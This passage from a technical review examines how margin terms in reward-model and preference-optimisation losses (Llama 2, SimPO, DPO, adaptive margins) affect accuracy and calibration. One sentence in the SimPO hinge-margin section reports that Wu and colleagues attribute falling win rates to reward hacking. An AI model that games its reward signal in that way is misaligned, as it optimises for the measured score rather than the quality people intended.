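| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
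| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, and most come from the clearest pairs. Going from the small to the large margin adds 0.3 points on "significantly better" pairs and subtracts 0.7 on near-ties, so the overall average doesn't improve. That average is lower than the simple mean of the four rows (65.1% without a margin), so the test set contains mostly weak preferences.

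Some of these differences could be noise. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches of annotations. Even with 14,000 test pairs, the sampling error of a single accuracy figure would be about 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are more reliable than that because all three were tested on the same pairs, but the table has no error bars, and a half-point gain in the average is weak evidence. The 1.6-point gain on "significantly better" pairs is more convincing.

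This pattern makes sense because the margin shifts the training signal toward pairs with a clear winner. When the two scores in a pair are tied, the plain loss gives the pair a weight of 0.50, regardless of how much better one answer is. The large margins raise that weight to 0.95 for a "significantly better" pair and leave it at 0.50 for a pair rated nearly equal. Touvron and colleagues were happy with this trade-off because they considered accuracy on the more distinct answers the most important for improving the chat model.

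The ablation also changes two things at once. Adding the margin alters the shape of the loss and gives the model the ratings, which the plain version never gets. The accuracy gain could come from either change.

### Scores that split into two groups

Touvron and colleagues also plotted a histogram of the scores that the three models gave to test answers, which is more relevant to confidence. Adding a margin made the scores more extreme, in what they call a "binary split pattern", and the larger margin made the split stronger. They concluded that future work should invest in reward calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

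This is the direction that the theory predicts. One can even work out roughly how overconfident the large-margin model would be at the optimum. Suppose the model can tell the four kinds of pair apart, gives every pair of one kind the same size of gap, and is right as often as the table shows. The formula for the best gap then implies these confidences:

- "significantly better": 98% confidence, 81% accuracy
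- "better": 89% confidence, 68% accuracy
- "slightly better": 68% confidence, 61% accuracy
- "negligibly better / unsure": 54% confidence, 54% accuracy

With the small margins, the first three confidences would be 90%, 74% and 62%, much closer to the accuracies. These figures are calculated for an idealised model, and nobody has published the corresponding measurements for Meta's actual reward models.

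The histogram can't replace those measurements. It shows the scores of single answers, pooled across prompts, whereas a preference probability depends on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Answers to an easy prompt and a hard one can both score high, and the histogram doesn't show how either compares with the other answer to its prompt.

The split may also look more dramatic than the underlying change. The example scores that Meta published, such as 0.98 for helpfulness, lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that the team passed raw scores through a sigmoid before reporting them. If the histogram uses the same scale, stretching the raw scores evenly could produce the split by itself. Raw scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 form a single hump around 0.5 after the sigmoid, but with a standard deviation of 3, most scores fall near 0 and 1.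 The two groups in the histogram could therefore come from a single group of raw scores that was rescaled, which a developer could undo by dividing by a constant. They could also come from the uneven stretching that the theory predicts, which no single divisor can undo.

Confusingly, Touvron and colleagues also write that their reward models are "well calibrated" with human preferences. Their evidence comes from a separate test in which three annotators rated each answer's quality on a seven-point scale. The team plotted the average reward score at each rating, with a band of one standard deviation, for helpfulness and for safety. The plots support using the score to grade a single answer, even though the models learned only from comparisons.

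But average scores can rise steadily with quality even if the preference probabilities they imply are inaccurate. Doubling every raw score would preserve the rise while making every implied preference more extreme. The test also has no comparison without the margin. Meta can therefore be right both that the scores track quality on average and that the margin makes them too extreme to read as probabilities.

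### Later tests of rating-based margins

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, saying that the improvements had diminished as it scaled up the data, but it gave no figures. The decision is decent evidence that a rating-based margin adds little accuracy when preference data are plentiful.

Meta's stated reason for removing the margin was a lack of benefit, so the removal isn't evidence that the margin had harmed calibration. It also doesn't suggest that the stretched gaps disappear with more data. In the theory, the best gap doesn't depend on the number of pairs, and more data should bring a model closer to it, at least where the model learns patterns across pairs.

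Meta also changed the training data for Llama 3, which complicates the comparison. It trained the reward model only on pairs whose winner was "significantly better" or "better", and discarded the closer ones. The remaining pairs would all have had a margin of 2 or 3 under the large Llama 2 scheme. A margin that varies so little can't help a model separate clear wins from near-ties, so it's unsurprising if it stopped improving the results.

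In an independent test, the margin reduced average accuracy. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data sets, and took the margins from the data's quality scores. They tuned the learning rate for each loss and tested on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark with four categories.

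| RewardBench category | Gemma 2B, no margin | Gemma 2B, margin | Llama 3.2 3B, no margin | Llama 3.2 3B, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Chat-Hard | 40.4% | 37.5% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| Safety | 78.0% | 78.7% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| Reasoning | 75.4% | 73.0% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Average | 72.3% | 71.2% | 75.2% | 74.2% |

Both models improved on ordinary chat, where the better answer is usually obvious, and got worse on Chat-Hard and Reasoning, where a single flaw can decide which answer is better. In Meta's ablation, the margin also helped more on easy pairs than on hard ones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to noisy margin labels.

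Their main result suggests another explanation. They show that the size of a training update depends on the product of two factors: how wrong the predicted gap is, and how far apart the two answers are in the model's internal representation. Answers that differ by one logical error are close together, so these pairs get weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. A margin changes only the first factor. If annotators give the highest ratings to pairs that look very different, the margin enlarges updates that were already large, and subtle pairs have even less relative influence on training. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain which categories suffered.

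Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, got better results with ratings. They asked GPT-4 to grade pairs from HH, Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless dialogues, on a four-step scale like Meta's. The margin raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set. It also widened the distribution of reward gaps.

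Qin and colleagues count the wider gaps as an improvement. Without a margin, their models' gaps cluster around zero, and they read this as a lack of confidence that leaves good and bad answers poorly separated. But a model that is right on 61% of pairs should have small gaps. If it is calibrated and equally confident about every pair, each gap is only 0.44. Accuracy rose by just 0.9 points with the margin, too little to justify the wider gaps. Qin and colleagues did not check whether the gaps matched how often people agreed with the model. This is probably the clearest case in the literature of treating a larger gap as good in itself.

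Some experiments with "margin" in the name don't belong in this comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" whose margins of 1, 3 and 10 multiply the loss instead of reducing the reward gap inside it. Xie and colleagues also tested a multiplied version, which they list separately. Unlike a margin, a multiplier doesn't necessarily change the preference strength that a model learns from the loss.

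### Margins that the model computes

Ratings cost money and are noisy, so several groups compute the margin from a model's outputs. These groups differ on which pairs should get the large margins.

Besides testing GPT-4's ratings, Qin and colleagues tried a rule that needs no extra labels. They calculate the average reward gap in each training batch, use it as the margin for pairs whose gap is below average, and apply the plain loss to the rest. This improved accuracy over the plain loss in all 30 combinations of five base models and six data sets. The largest gain was on HH with Pythia-410M, the smallest model, from 58.9% to 65.2%. Averaged over the six data sets, the gain was 2.1 points for that model and 0.4 points for Llama-7B-chat, the largest. Perhaps stronger models, like larger data sets, leave less for a margin to improve.

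Unlike a fixed margin, which inflates confidence, this rule's margin depends on the current gaps and can raise or lower confidence. In a batch with an average gap of 1, a pair with a 60–40 split in votes falls below the average whichever way people vote, so it gets a margin of 1 and its confidence rises to 68%. Confidence falls slightly in a batch of pairs that the model can't tell apart, with 75% of the labels pointing the same way. The pairs that the model ranks correctly are above the average and get no margin, while those it ranks wrongly get one. If we treat the average as fixed during each training step, the gap settles at about 0.98 instead of 1.10, which lowers confidence from 75% to 73%.

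*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sets the margin to a continuous estimate of each preference's strength, so clear pairs again get larger margins. Adding the margin to all the data improved the model's predictions of preferences. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest estimated preferences, the margin alone made little difference, which the paper explains by noting that the scores on those pairs were already far apart. Any such scheme can reinforce its own errors, because if the estimate overstates a preference's strength, the margin trains the model towards the overstatement.

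Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, built reward models for role-playing chatbots, using a margin based on the reward model's ability to generate text. Their reward model kept the part that predicts words. The margin is

M = log-probability of the preferred answer − log-probability of the rejected answer,

both according to the reward model itself. The margin is large when the model would have been much more likely to write the preferred answer. It is negative when the model would sooner have written the rejected one, and the loss then demands less separation than usual. A small extra loss on the preferred answers keeps the model's writing ability from decaying.

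The training data had fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of two qualities, and the tests used both characters seen in training and new ones. Average agreement with human labels on consistency with the character's background was 56.5% with the plain loss, 65.0% with the margin and 68.6% with the margin and the extra loss. For the character's attractiveness, the figures were 55.1%, 61.5% and 66.4%. The advertised improvement of 13 points also includes a method for generating more training data, so the margin accounts for roughly half to two thirds of it. The plain model was close to guessing on new characters (50.8% and 52.0%), which left a lot of room for improvement.

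The effect was smaller on general tasks. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 curated pairs from the Skywork data set and compared three versions:

| Benchmark | No margin | Margin from GPT-4o | Margin from the model's own likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.4% | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| JudgeBench | 66.8% | 66.2% | 68.1% |

JudgeBench contains harder pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. On this benchmark, the likelihood-based margin improved the coding score from 59.5% to 66.7%, but the mathematics score fell from 85.7% to 75.0%.

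As written, the paper's formula sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so these margins could be very large. If two 100-token answers differ by 0.1 per token on average, the margin is 10. A fixed margin of that size would push σ(Δ) above 0.9999 even on a 60–40 pair. Long rejected answers would also tend to produce large margins, because their total log-probability is low. Averaging over tokens would avoid both problems, and the code may well do that.

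Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, turn Meta's rule around and give the largest margins to the pairs that the model finds hardest to separate. Each combination of a preferred and a rejected answer in a batch gets a difficulty between roughly 0 and 1:

difficulty = ½ × similarity of the two answers + ½ × (1 − σ(gap)).

Similarity here means closeness in the model's internal representation. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 have a difficulty of 0.68, while two with a similarity of 0.5 and a gap of 3 have a difficulty of 0.27. The method then weights these difficulties using optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items with the lowest total penalty. The weighted sum for each pair is its margin.

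A margin inflates confidence most on near-ties, so in theory this rule looks especially bad for calibration. The error is modest, though, since a margin of 0.68 would move a pair with a 60–40 preference split to about 64% confidence. Similar answers also aren't always near-ties. Two proofs that differ in one line can have a clear winner, and a model that gives them almost equal scores is underconfident about that pair.

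Li and colleagues compare the method with the plain loss and with a fixed margin of 1.0. The first four rows of the table show models built on Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

| Test | No margin | Fixed margin of 1.0 | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 69.8% | 81.3% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
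| RewardBench | 64.5% | 66.1% | 74.1% |
| Average of the first three, after training with 20% label noise | 72.4% | 74.0% | 76.2% |

Differences in training set-up may explain part of the large gains in the first four rows of the right-hand column, because Li and colleagues took the figures for the other two columns from an earlier paper by another group. Their four RewardBench category scores also average 73.2%, not the 74.1% they report. The last row comes from their own test on 20,000 Skywork pairs, where the adaptive margin's lead over the plain loss shrinks to 3.8 points.

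The middle column, which shows the fixed margin, is more useful for judging margins in general. A fixed margin involves no ratings or estimates, so any gain must come from the shape of the loss. It added between 0.8 and 1.9 points on three of the four tests and lost half a point on the other. Within RewardBench, it raised Reasoning from 64.8% to 72.7% and lowered Safety from 59.9% to 56.8%. Xie and colleagues trained the same base model with score-based margins and twice as much data from the same collection, and they found that Reasoning fell and Safety rose. These opposite results make it hard to believe that margins have a general effect on either reasoning or safety pairs.

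### Calibration with and without the margin

None of the above comparisons of accuracy with and without a margin also includes the two models' expected calibration error (ECE). No one appears to have published an ECE comparison for a margin subtracted inside a reward model's loss, although research on reward model calibration has picked up since 2025.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the calibration of all the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate answers and the model must pick the correct one. But those models differ in base model, data and training recipe, so a difference in calibration between two of them can't be attributed to a margin. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) covers process reward models, which score the steps of a solution rather than comparing finished answers. Afsharrad and colleagues measure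 the size of the reward gap on pairs that a model ranks wrongly, which captures confident mistakes, but they compare the plain loss only with their ordinal loss, not with the margin loss.

It would be a mistake to fill this hole with the theoretical prediction and assume that margins always make calibration worse. Label noise can reverse the result. Suppose that a fifth of the training labels get flipped at random, as in the noise test by Li and colleagues, and that we judge the model against clean labels. The plain loss teaches the noisy shares, so the model is underconfident. A margin pushes confidence back up:

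| True share preferring A | Share in the noisy labels | Confidence, no margin | Confidence, m = 1 | 
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 56% | 61% |
| 75% | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| 90% | 74% | 74% | 85% |

At this level of noise, a margin of 1 comes close to cancelling the damage. A margin of 3 overshoots, turning the 75% pair into a 95% one. The calculation assumes the noise comes from careless errors, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button. When people disagree because they want different things, the minority votes are part of what the model should learn, and a margin that cancels them makes the model overconfident.

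So the size of the margin, the kind of disagreement in the data and the labels used for testing all affect the answer. An experiment would need to train one base model on the same pairs with different margins, such as 0, 1 and 3, and test it on held-out pairs that several people have labelled. It should report the Brier score as well as ECE because, as *Know What You Don't Know* points out, a model can get a perfect ECE by giving the same average answer every time. On Meta's test set, a model with 63% confidence on every pair and 63% accuracy would have an ECE of zero, although its confidence wouldn't distinguish clear preferences from near ties. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the actual outcome, penalises this failure to distinguish between pairs.

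The experiment should also convert gaps to probabilities in more than one way. Using the plain sigmoid shows what happens if a developer ignores the margin. Using the matched formula from the theory, or a temperature fitted on separate data, shows how much of the error is easy to correct. If the plain sigmoid gives badly overconfident probabilities and a correction fixes them, the margin has only changed how gaps map to probabilities. If the error remains after both corrections, the model has lost information about how strong the preferences are.

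Most of this would take very little work. Each of these teams already had to compute the reward gap on every test pair to calculate accuracy, and anyone who kept those gaps could calculate the ECE and Brier score in minutes.

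## Experiments that vary the margin in direct policy training

In a reward model, a margin changes only the scores. When a developer trains the policy directly, each score comes from the policy's own log-probabilities, so the model can meet a margin only by changing how likely it is to write particular words. SimPO is the simplest method for testing this because it applies one constant margin γ to every pair and has no reference policy.

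### Removing the margin from SimPO

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with and without the margin in two settings. In the "Base" setting, they first fine-tuned the pre-trained model on chat data, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. In the "Instruct" setting, they started from Mistral's released chat model, sampled five answers to each prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst as a preference pair.

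The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Arena-Hard is similar but uses 500 harder and more technical prompts.

| Win rate | Base, tuned margin | Base, γ = 0 | Instruct, tuned margin | Instruct, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.5% | 16.8% | 32.1% | 30.9% |
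| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 20.8% | 14.3% | 34.8% | 34.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 16.6% | 11.7% | 21.0% | 20.5% |

The standard error of the AlpacaEval win rates is a little over one point, so the Instruct differences could be noise, but the Base differences are too large to be noise.

The ablation removed a large margin from the Base setting and almost none from the Instruct setting, so it doesn't establish that margins matter less for a model that already chats well. Meng and colleagues used γ = 1.6 with β = 2.0 for Base and γ = 0.3 with β = 2.5 for Instruct, and these were the largest and smallest of the six values of γ they tried. Because they tuned γ, the small value for Instruct is weak evidence that the Instruct model would have gained little from a larger margin.

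Their search also started at 0.3 and left out zero, so the version without a margin probably used a β and a learning rate chosen for a loss with one, which would exaggerate the margin's benefit. Either way, the margin mattered less than averaging over tokens. Without that averaging, the length-controlled win rate fell to 11.9% in Base and 19.1% in Instruct.

### The margin per token

SimPO multiplies the mean log-probability per token by β, so the reward gap reaches γ when the two answers' means differ by γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that difference is 0.5 nats (natural-log units) per token. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, the preferred answer's geometric mean token probability has to be 1.65 times the rejected answer's to reach the margin, for example 0.66 against 0.40. If both answers are 200 tokens long, their total log-probabilities then differ by 100 nats.

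The same γ means different things at different values of β, so γ/β is the number to compare across runs. These are the settings that Meng and colleagues used:

| Setting | β | γ | γ/β, in nats per token | Ratio of mean token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
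| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs ranked by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The last row has the largest γ but the second-smallest margin per token. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses γ for the margin already divided by β, so its "γ = 0.3" for SimPO on Llama 3 is the γ = 3 of the last row. That per-token margin is 2.5 times the one for Mistral-Instruct, whose γ is also 0.3 in SimPO's original notation.

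Two runs with the same γ/β can still differ, because β also controls how sharply a pair's gradient weight falls around the target, γ/β. The weight is σ(β(γ/β − g)), where g is the pair's gap in mean log-probability. With a target of 0.5 and a gap of 0.9, the weight is 0.31 at β = 2 and 0.02 at β = 10. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10 with the per-token target fixed, the win rate rose and then levelled off. *ξ-DPO* (2026) warns that the effect of β is hard to predict. A larger β puts more weight on badly misordered pairs and less on well-separated ones, and data sets differ in how many they have of each.

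A developer who changes β but not γ therefore changes both the target and the fade. Meng and colleagues found that raising β kept the policy closer to its starting point. If they held γ constant in that test, the per-token target also shrank, so either change or both could have caused the result.

### Wider gaps and less likely answers

Meng and colleagues also trained the Base model with a range of margins. As the margin γ grew, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. The learned reward gaps varied more, and the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers dropped. With too large a margin, the quality of the generated text broke down.

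The larger margin plausibly improved ranking accuracy by keeping more pairs contributing to training. A constant margin leaves the sign of the best gap unchanged, so it should not affect accuracy at the optimum, but Meng and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data and probably stopped far from that point.

The drop in likelihood is the most important result for the question of confidence. It can occur even as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, as an invented example shows. Suppose the mean log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers are −0.8 and −1.0 with a small margin, and −1.2 and −2.2 with a large one. At β = 2, the larger margin raises the implied preference σ(Δ) from 60% to 88%, so the model separates the two answers much more sharply. But it is less confident in the text of the preferred answer, whose mean token probability falls from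 0.45 to 0.30.

*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related method, which adds terms for how evenly information is spread over an answer. At γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell more sharply the larger the margin. The paper takes this as confirmation that a larger γ "flattens the probability distribution". That phrase could mislead, because the curves that flattened in the SimPO study were histograms of rewards and likelihoods across many answers. A flatter histogram of that kind doesn't mean that the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens.

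Meng and colleagues hypothesize that choosing γ means balancing an accurate picture of the true rewards against "maintaining a well-calibrated likelihood", and they leave this to future work. Their plots don't test the hypothesis, because they don't compare the model's probabilities with how often it is right.

The plots also don't show how sure the model is of its own answers, because they cover only the preferred answers in the data. If those become less likely, other text must become more likely (researchers call this likelihood displacement). The freed probability might be spread over many alternatives, which would make the model less certain, or go almost entirely to one new answer. Researchers could test this by sampling answers from models trained with different margins and comparing the entropy of their next-token predictions, which measures how widely each prediction is spread. No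 one appears to have published such a comparison across values of γ, or one of expected calibration error.

Huang and colleagues argue from the gradient that SimPO must make models overconfident. They say training pushes the per-token gap between the preferred and rejected answers wider until it reaches γ/β, and infer that this drives the logits to extremes whether or not the answer is factually grounded. The push actually continues past γ/β, but weakens. The derivation also doesn't support the inference about logits, because the gap can grow when both answers become less likely and the rejected one falls much further, as happened in the sweeps.

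### Why the gap leaves each probability open

A loss that depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities has nothing to fix their level. If both fall by 50 nats, the loss doesn't change. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out which way they move. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make each answer more likely. After one small DPO step,

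change in log π(y₊) ≈ C (‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋)

change in log π(y₋) ≈ C (g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²).

C is a positive number that includes the learning rate and the pair's gradient weight. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g₊ − g₋‖², which is never negative, so to this approximation the gap can't shrink. The change in each answer's own probability, however, depends on the overlap g₊·g₋. If the squared lengths of g₊ and g₋ are 4 and 9 and the overlap is 5, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by −C and the rejected one's by −4C. The gap widens by 3C while both answers become less likely. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

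The overlap is large when the two answers share many words. One experiment tested this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", DPO made the correct one more likely. When both answers continued with identical words after the label, the correct answer became less likely, and the drop was bigger when the shared ending was longer. The label itself can still become more likely in these cases, because the loss comes from the shared words after it.

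For SimPO, the condition has the same form, with each gradient divided by the answer's length. The margin γ is not part of the condition and affects the step only through C, in the weight σ(γ − Δ). So for one step on one pair, a larger margin can't turn a fall in the preferred answer's probability into a rise. It makes the rise or fall larger and keeps it going for longer. This would explain why the likelihood of preferred answers fell further as γ grew, though across a whole data set the margin also changes how much each pair counts.

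A second reason is that a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. A preferred answer with a mean token probability of 0.7 can gain at most 0.36 nats per token, even if the model becomes certain of every token. Suppose the two answers start with the same mean log-probability per token and the target margin is 0.8 nats, as in the Mistral-Base setting. Then at least 0.44 nats must come from making the rejected answer less likely, and a larger margin raises that minimum.

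The change is also unlikely to be even across an answer. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) measured each token's gradient in a Llama 3 model during SimPO training. Most tokens had small gradients, and the few with very large ones were mainly tokens to which the model had given low probability. A margin of 100 nats spread evenly over 200 tokens is half a nat per token. If a tenth of the tokens supplied all of it, each would have to shift by 5 nats, a factor of about 150 in probability. An average over the answer could therefore hide a few words on which the model has become extremely certain.

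A loss with a margin doesn't always make answers less likely. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with several losses on pairs of Reddit summaries. Under DPO, SimPO and IPO, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely. SLiC-HF has a hinge margin, but it made the preferred answers more likely because it includes a separate term that raises their probability. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) adds a constraint to a SimPO-style loss and reports gaps similar to SimPO's, with a smaller fall in both probabilities.

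Adding a term to keep the preferred text likely can make chat responses worse, though. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO on Llama 3, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 56% to 64%. In maths there may be only one right continuation, so lowering its probability hurts accuracy. Open-ended chat allows many good answers, and the one in the data set is often not the best the model could write.

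### Constant and score-based offsets in DPO

Meng and colleagues also tested a constant margin γ in DPO. Although the margin helped SimPO in the Base setting, it left DPO's length-controlled win rate almost unchanged on Mistral-Base (15.1% without it, 15.2% with it) and lowered the rate on Mistral-Instruct from 26.8% to 23.0%.

Their explanation is that DPO already contains a margin. Its reward gap is β times the policy's log-ratio of preferred to rejected answer, minus β times the same log-ratio under the reference policy. The second term acts as a target margin that differs from pair to pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that this built-in margin is negative whenever the reference policy favours the rejected answer. If the reference favours it by 20 nats and β is 0.1, the built-in margin is −2, and a policy that still favours the rejected answer by 10 nats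 has a reward gap of +1. Adding a constant raises all these margins equally without correcting the differences between them.

Amini and colleagues had more success with an offset that depends on the pair. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using scores from a sentiment classifier. They ran DPO with and without the offset at 14 values of β and compared the share of positive reviews with the KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, every run that no other run beat on both measures used the offset. With 7,500 pairs, 66% of such runs did. In a similar test on reducing toxic text, DPO with the offset cut toxicity by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while plain DPO barely reduced it. The advantage shrank with 10,000 pairs.

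These results are weaker evidence about large margins than they seem, because the offset was the logarithm of the difference in score, which is negative when the difference is below 1. In the film-review task, scores ran from 0 for negative reviews to 2 for positive ones. A pair with opposite sentiments got an offset between 0 and 0.69. Two positive reviews with scores of 1.99 and 1.95 got an offset of −3.2, which reduces the pair's gradient weight at a tie from 0.50 to 0.04. The method therefore did little to strengthen the clear pairs and nearly discarded the near-ties. If the toxicity scores were probabilities, no offset in that task was above zero.

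This also complicates their test of the offset's size. They multiplied the offset by α, which ranged from 0 (plain DPO) to 1, and fixed β at 0.5. Higher values of α tended to give more positive reviews and a larger KL divergence, and the most positive models had α = 1. But raising α lowers the margins of near-ties much more than it raises those of clear pairs.

The paper's comparison of offset formulas is a better test of positive margins. Using the plain difference in score, without the logarithm, makes every offset positive. Both versions reached about 80% positive reviews, but the KL divergence was about 1 with the plain difference and 0.4 with the logarithm. So when every pair needed a positive margin, the policy moved much further from its starting point for the same result. The comparison covers only one small model on one task, and KL divergence doesn't measure confidence, because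 a policy can move away from its reference by becoming either more or less certain.

In the third task, summarising Reddit posts, the offset came from human ratings on a seven-point scale and was never negative. The effect was small. In direct comparisons on 100 posts, the offset version beat plain DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. Each figure has a sampling error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

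### Ending the push at the margin

In SimPO's loss, γ sets a target for the gap and also changes how strongly training pushes on every pair, including pairs already past the target. Wu and colleagues separate these effects by replacing the logistic curve with a hinge. Their loss is max(0, γ − g), where g is the gap. It gives every pair below the margin the same weight and gives the others no weight.

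The experiments used margins γ from 0 to 1 nat per token, in steps of 0.2, on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. As γ increased, the mean gap over the training pairs kept rising, while the win rates rose and then fell, as in the SimPO sweep. The hinge loss stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches γ, so the decline can't come from unlimited widening beyond the margin. Requiring too large a gap was enough to make the models worse. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking.

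At γ = 0.4, 48% of the pairs had passed the margin by step 200 of 467, and 58% by step 400, so about half the data was no longer contributing. The model still did slightly better than SimPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 57.7% compared with SimPO's 55.6% on Llama 3, and 73.6% compared with 72.4% on Gemma 2.

Another variant allows a tighter comparison because it differs from SimPO only above the margin, where it sets the weights to zero, so pairs that have met the target no longer contribute to training. Its length-controlled win rate was 0.5 points higher than SimPO's on Llama 3 and 1.7 points higher on Gemma 2, and its Arena-Hard score was about 2 points higher on each. These gains are small, but there is no sign that training on pairs past the margin helped. A developer worried about ever-growing gaps could probably stop doing so without hurting chat quality.

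Wu and colleagues also changed the margin during training. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 worked better than a fixed margin, but lowering it only to 0.8 or raising it from 0 to 0.2 worked worse. They suggest that the model benefits from strong updates early in training and overfits if those updates continue.

They describe the model as confident on a pair that has passed the margin, but this is confidence only in the ranking of the two answers. A pair with mean token probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15 has a log-probability gap of 0.69 nats and passes a margin of 0.4, although the model would be unlikely to write either answer.

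### Margins that vary between pairs

Several groups have replaced the constant margin with one that adapts to each pair, but they disagree about which pairs should get larger margins. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise the margin where the policy's reward gap is already wide and lower it where the gap is narrow, because they treat a narrow gap as a sign of a doubtful label. They choose the margins by minimising the training loss over them, which lowers the margins most for pairs with narrow gaps. A penalty keeps the margins from drifting too far apart.

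Applying this to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points on Llama 3, 1.9 on Mistral, 1.1 on Gemma 2 and 5.7 on Qwen 2.5. The standard errors are about 1.4 points, so only the Qwen gain is clearly larger than noise. The gains on Arena-Hard were between 2.2 and 6.7 points.

If the method worked by discounting bad labels, it should help more when more labels are bad. Sun and colleagues tested this on Mistral by flipping some labels at random. The method's average lead over SimPO across three win rates fell from 2.1 points with the original labels to 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped.

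They also argue, partly correctly, that lowering a pair's margin amounts to label smoothing, which is training on soft labels. Their formula equates the values of the two losses, which gives a negative amount of smoothing for a correctly ranked pair with a lowered margin. Training uses the gradients, and equating those gives the sign they intend. But on a pair with one label, the loss with a lowered margin keeps falling as the gap grows, while the loss with a soft label reaches its minimum at a finite gap. Their method therefore slows the growth of confidence on doubtful pairs without capping it.

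Feedback is also a risk, because the policy's own gap sets the margin. A pair that the policy has separated widely, rightly or wrongly, gets a higher margin and a stronger push to separate it further. Sun and colleagues evaluated their models by win rates and didn't check whether the gaps matched how often people agree.

*Margin Adaptive DPO*, by contrast, first trains a reward model to estimate the reward gap between the two answers. It then reweights the DPO loss so that the effective target is higher for hard pairs and lower for easy ones, which is meant to stop the policy from overfitting pairs with an obvious winner. *AMaPO* (2025) makes the margin depend on whether the policy currently ranks the pair correctly. It argues that DPO and SimPO overfit some pairs and underfit others because their margins don't take this into account.

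These schemes would have opposite effects on preference strength. Giving the largest margins to the pairs that differ most strengthens preferences that are already strong, while giving them to hard pairs exaggerates preferences between nearly equal responses, where the theory predicts the worst overconfidence. Benchmarks that record only which model wins can't show this difference.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers margins for DPO from human comparisons of preference strength. Annotators see two preference pairs and say which preference is stronger, so they don't have to give numerical ratings. The paper tests two ways of selecting these comparisons. The model trained with random selection generated better text than DPO with fixed or score-based margins. The model trained with iterative selection generated worse text than the random-selection model, although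 it ranked held-out pairs from the same source more accurately. In the SimPO sweep, too, the model that ranked pairs most accurately did not generate the best text.

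## Comparisons with other ways of teaching preference strength

Ratings such as "much better" can set margins, or they can instead set how much a pair counts in training, the model's target probability, or the target range for its reward gap. Since 2024, several teams have compared these options on shared data, mostly by checking how often each model picks the better answer.

### Weights in place of margins

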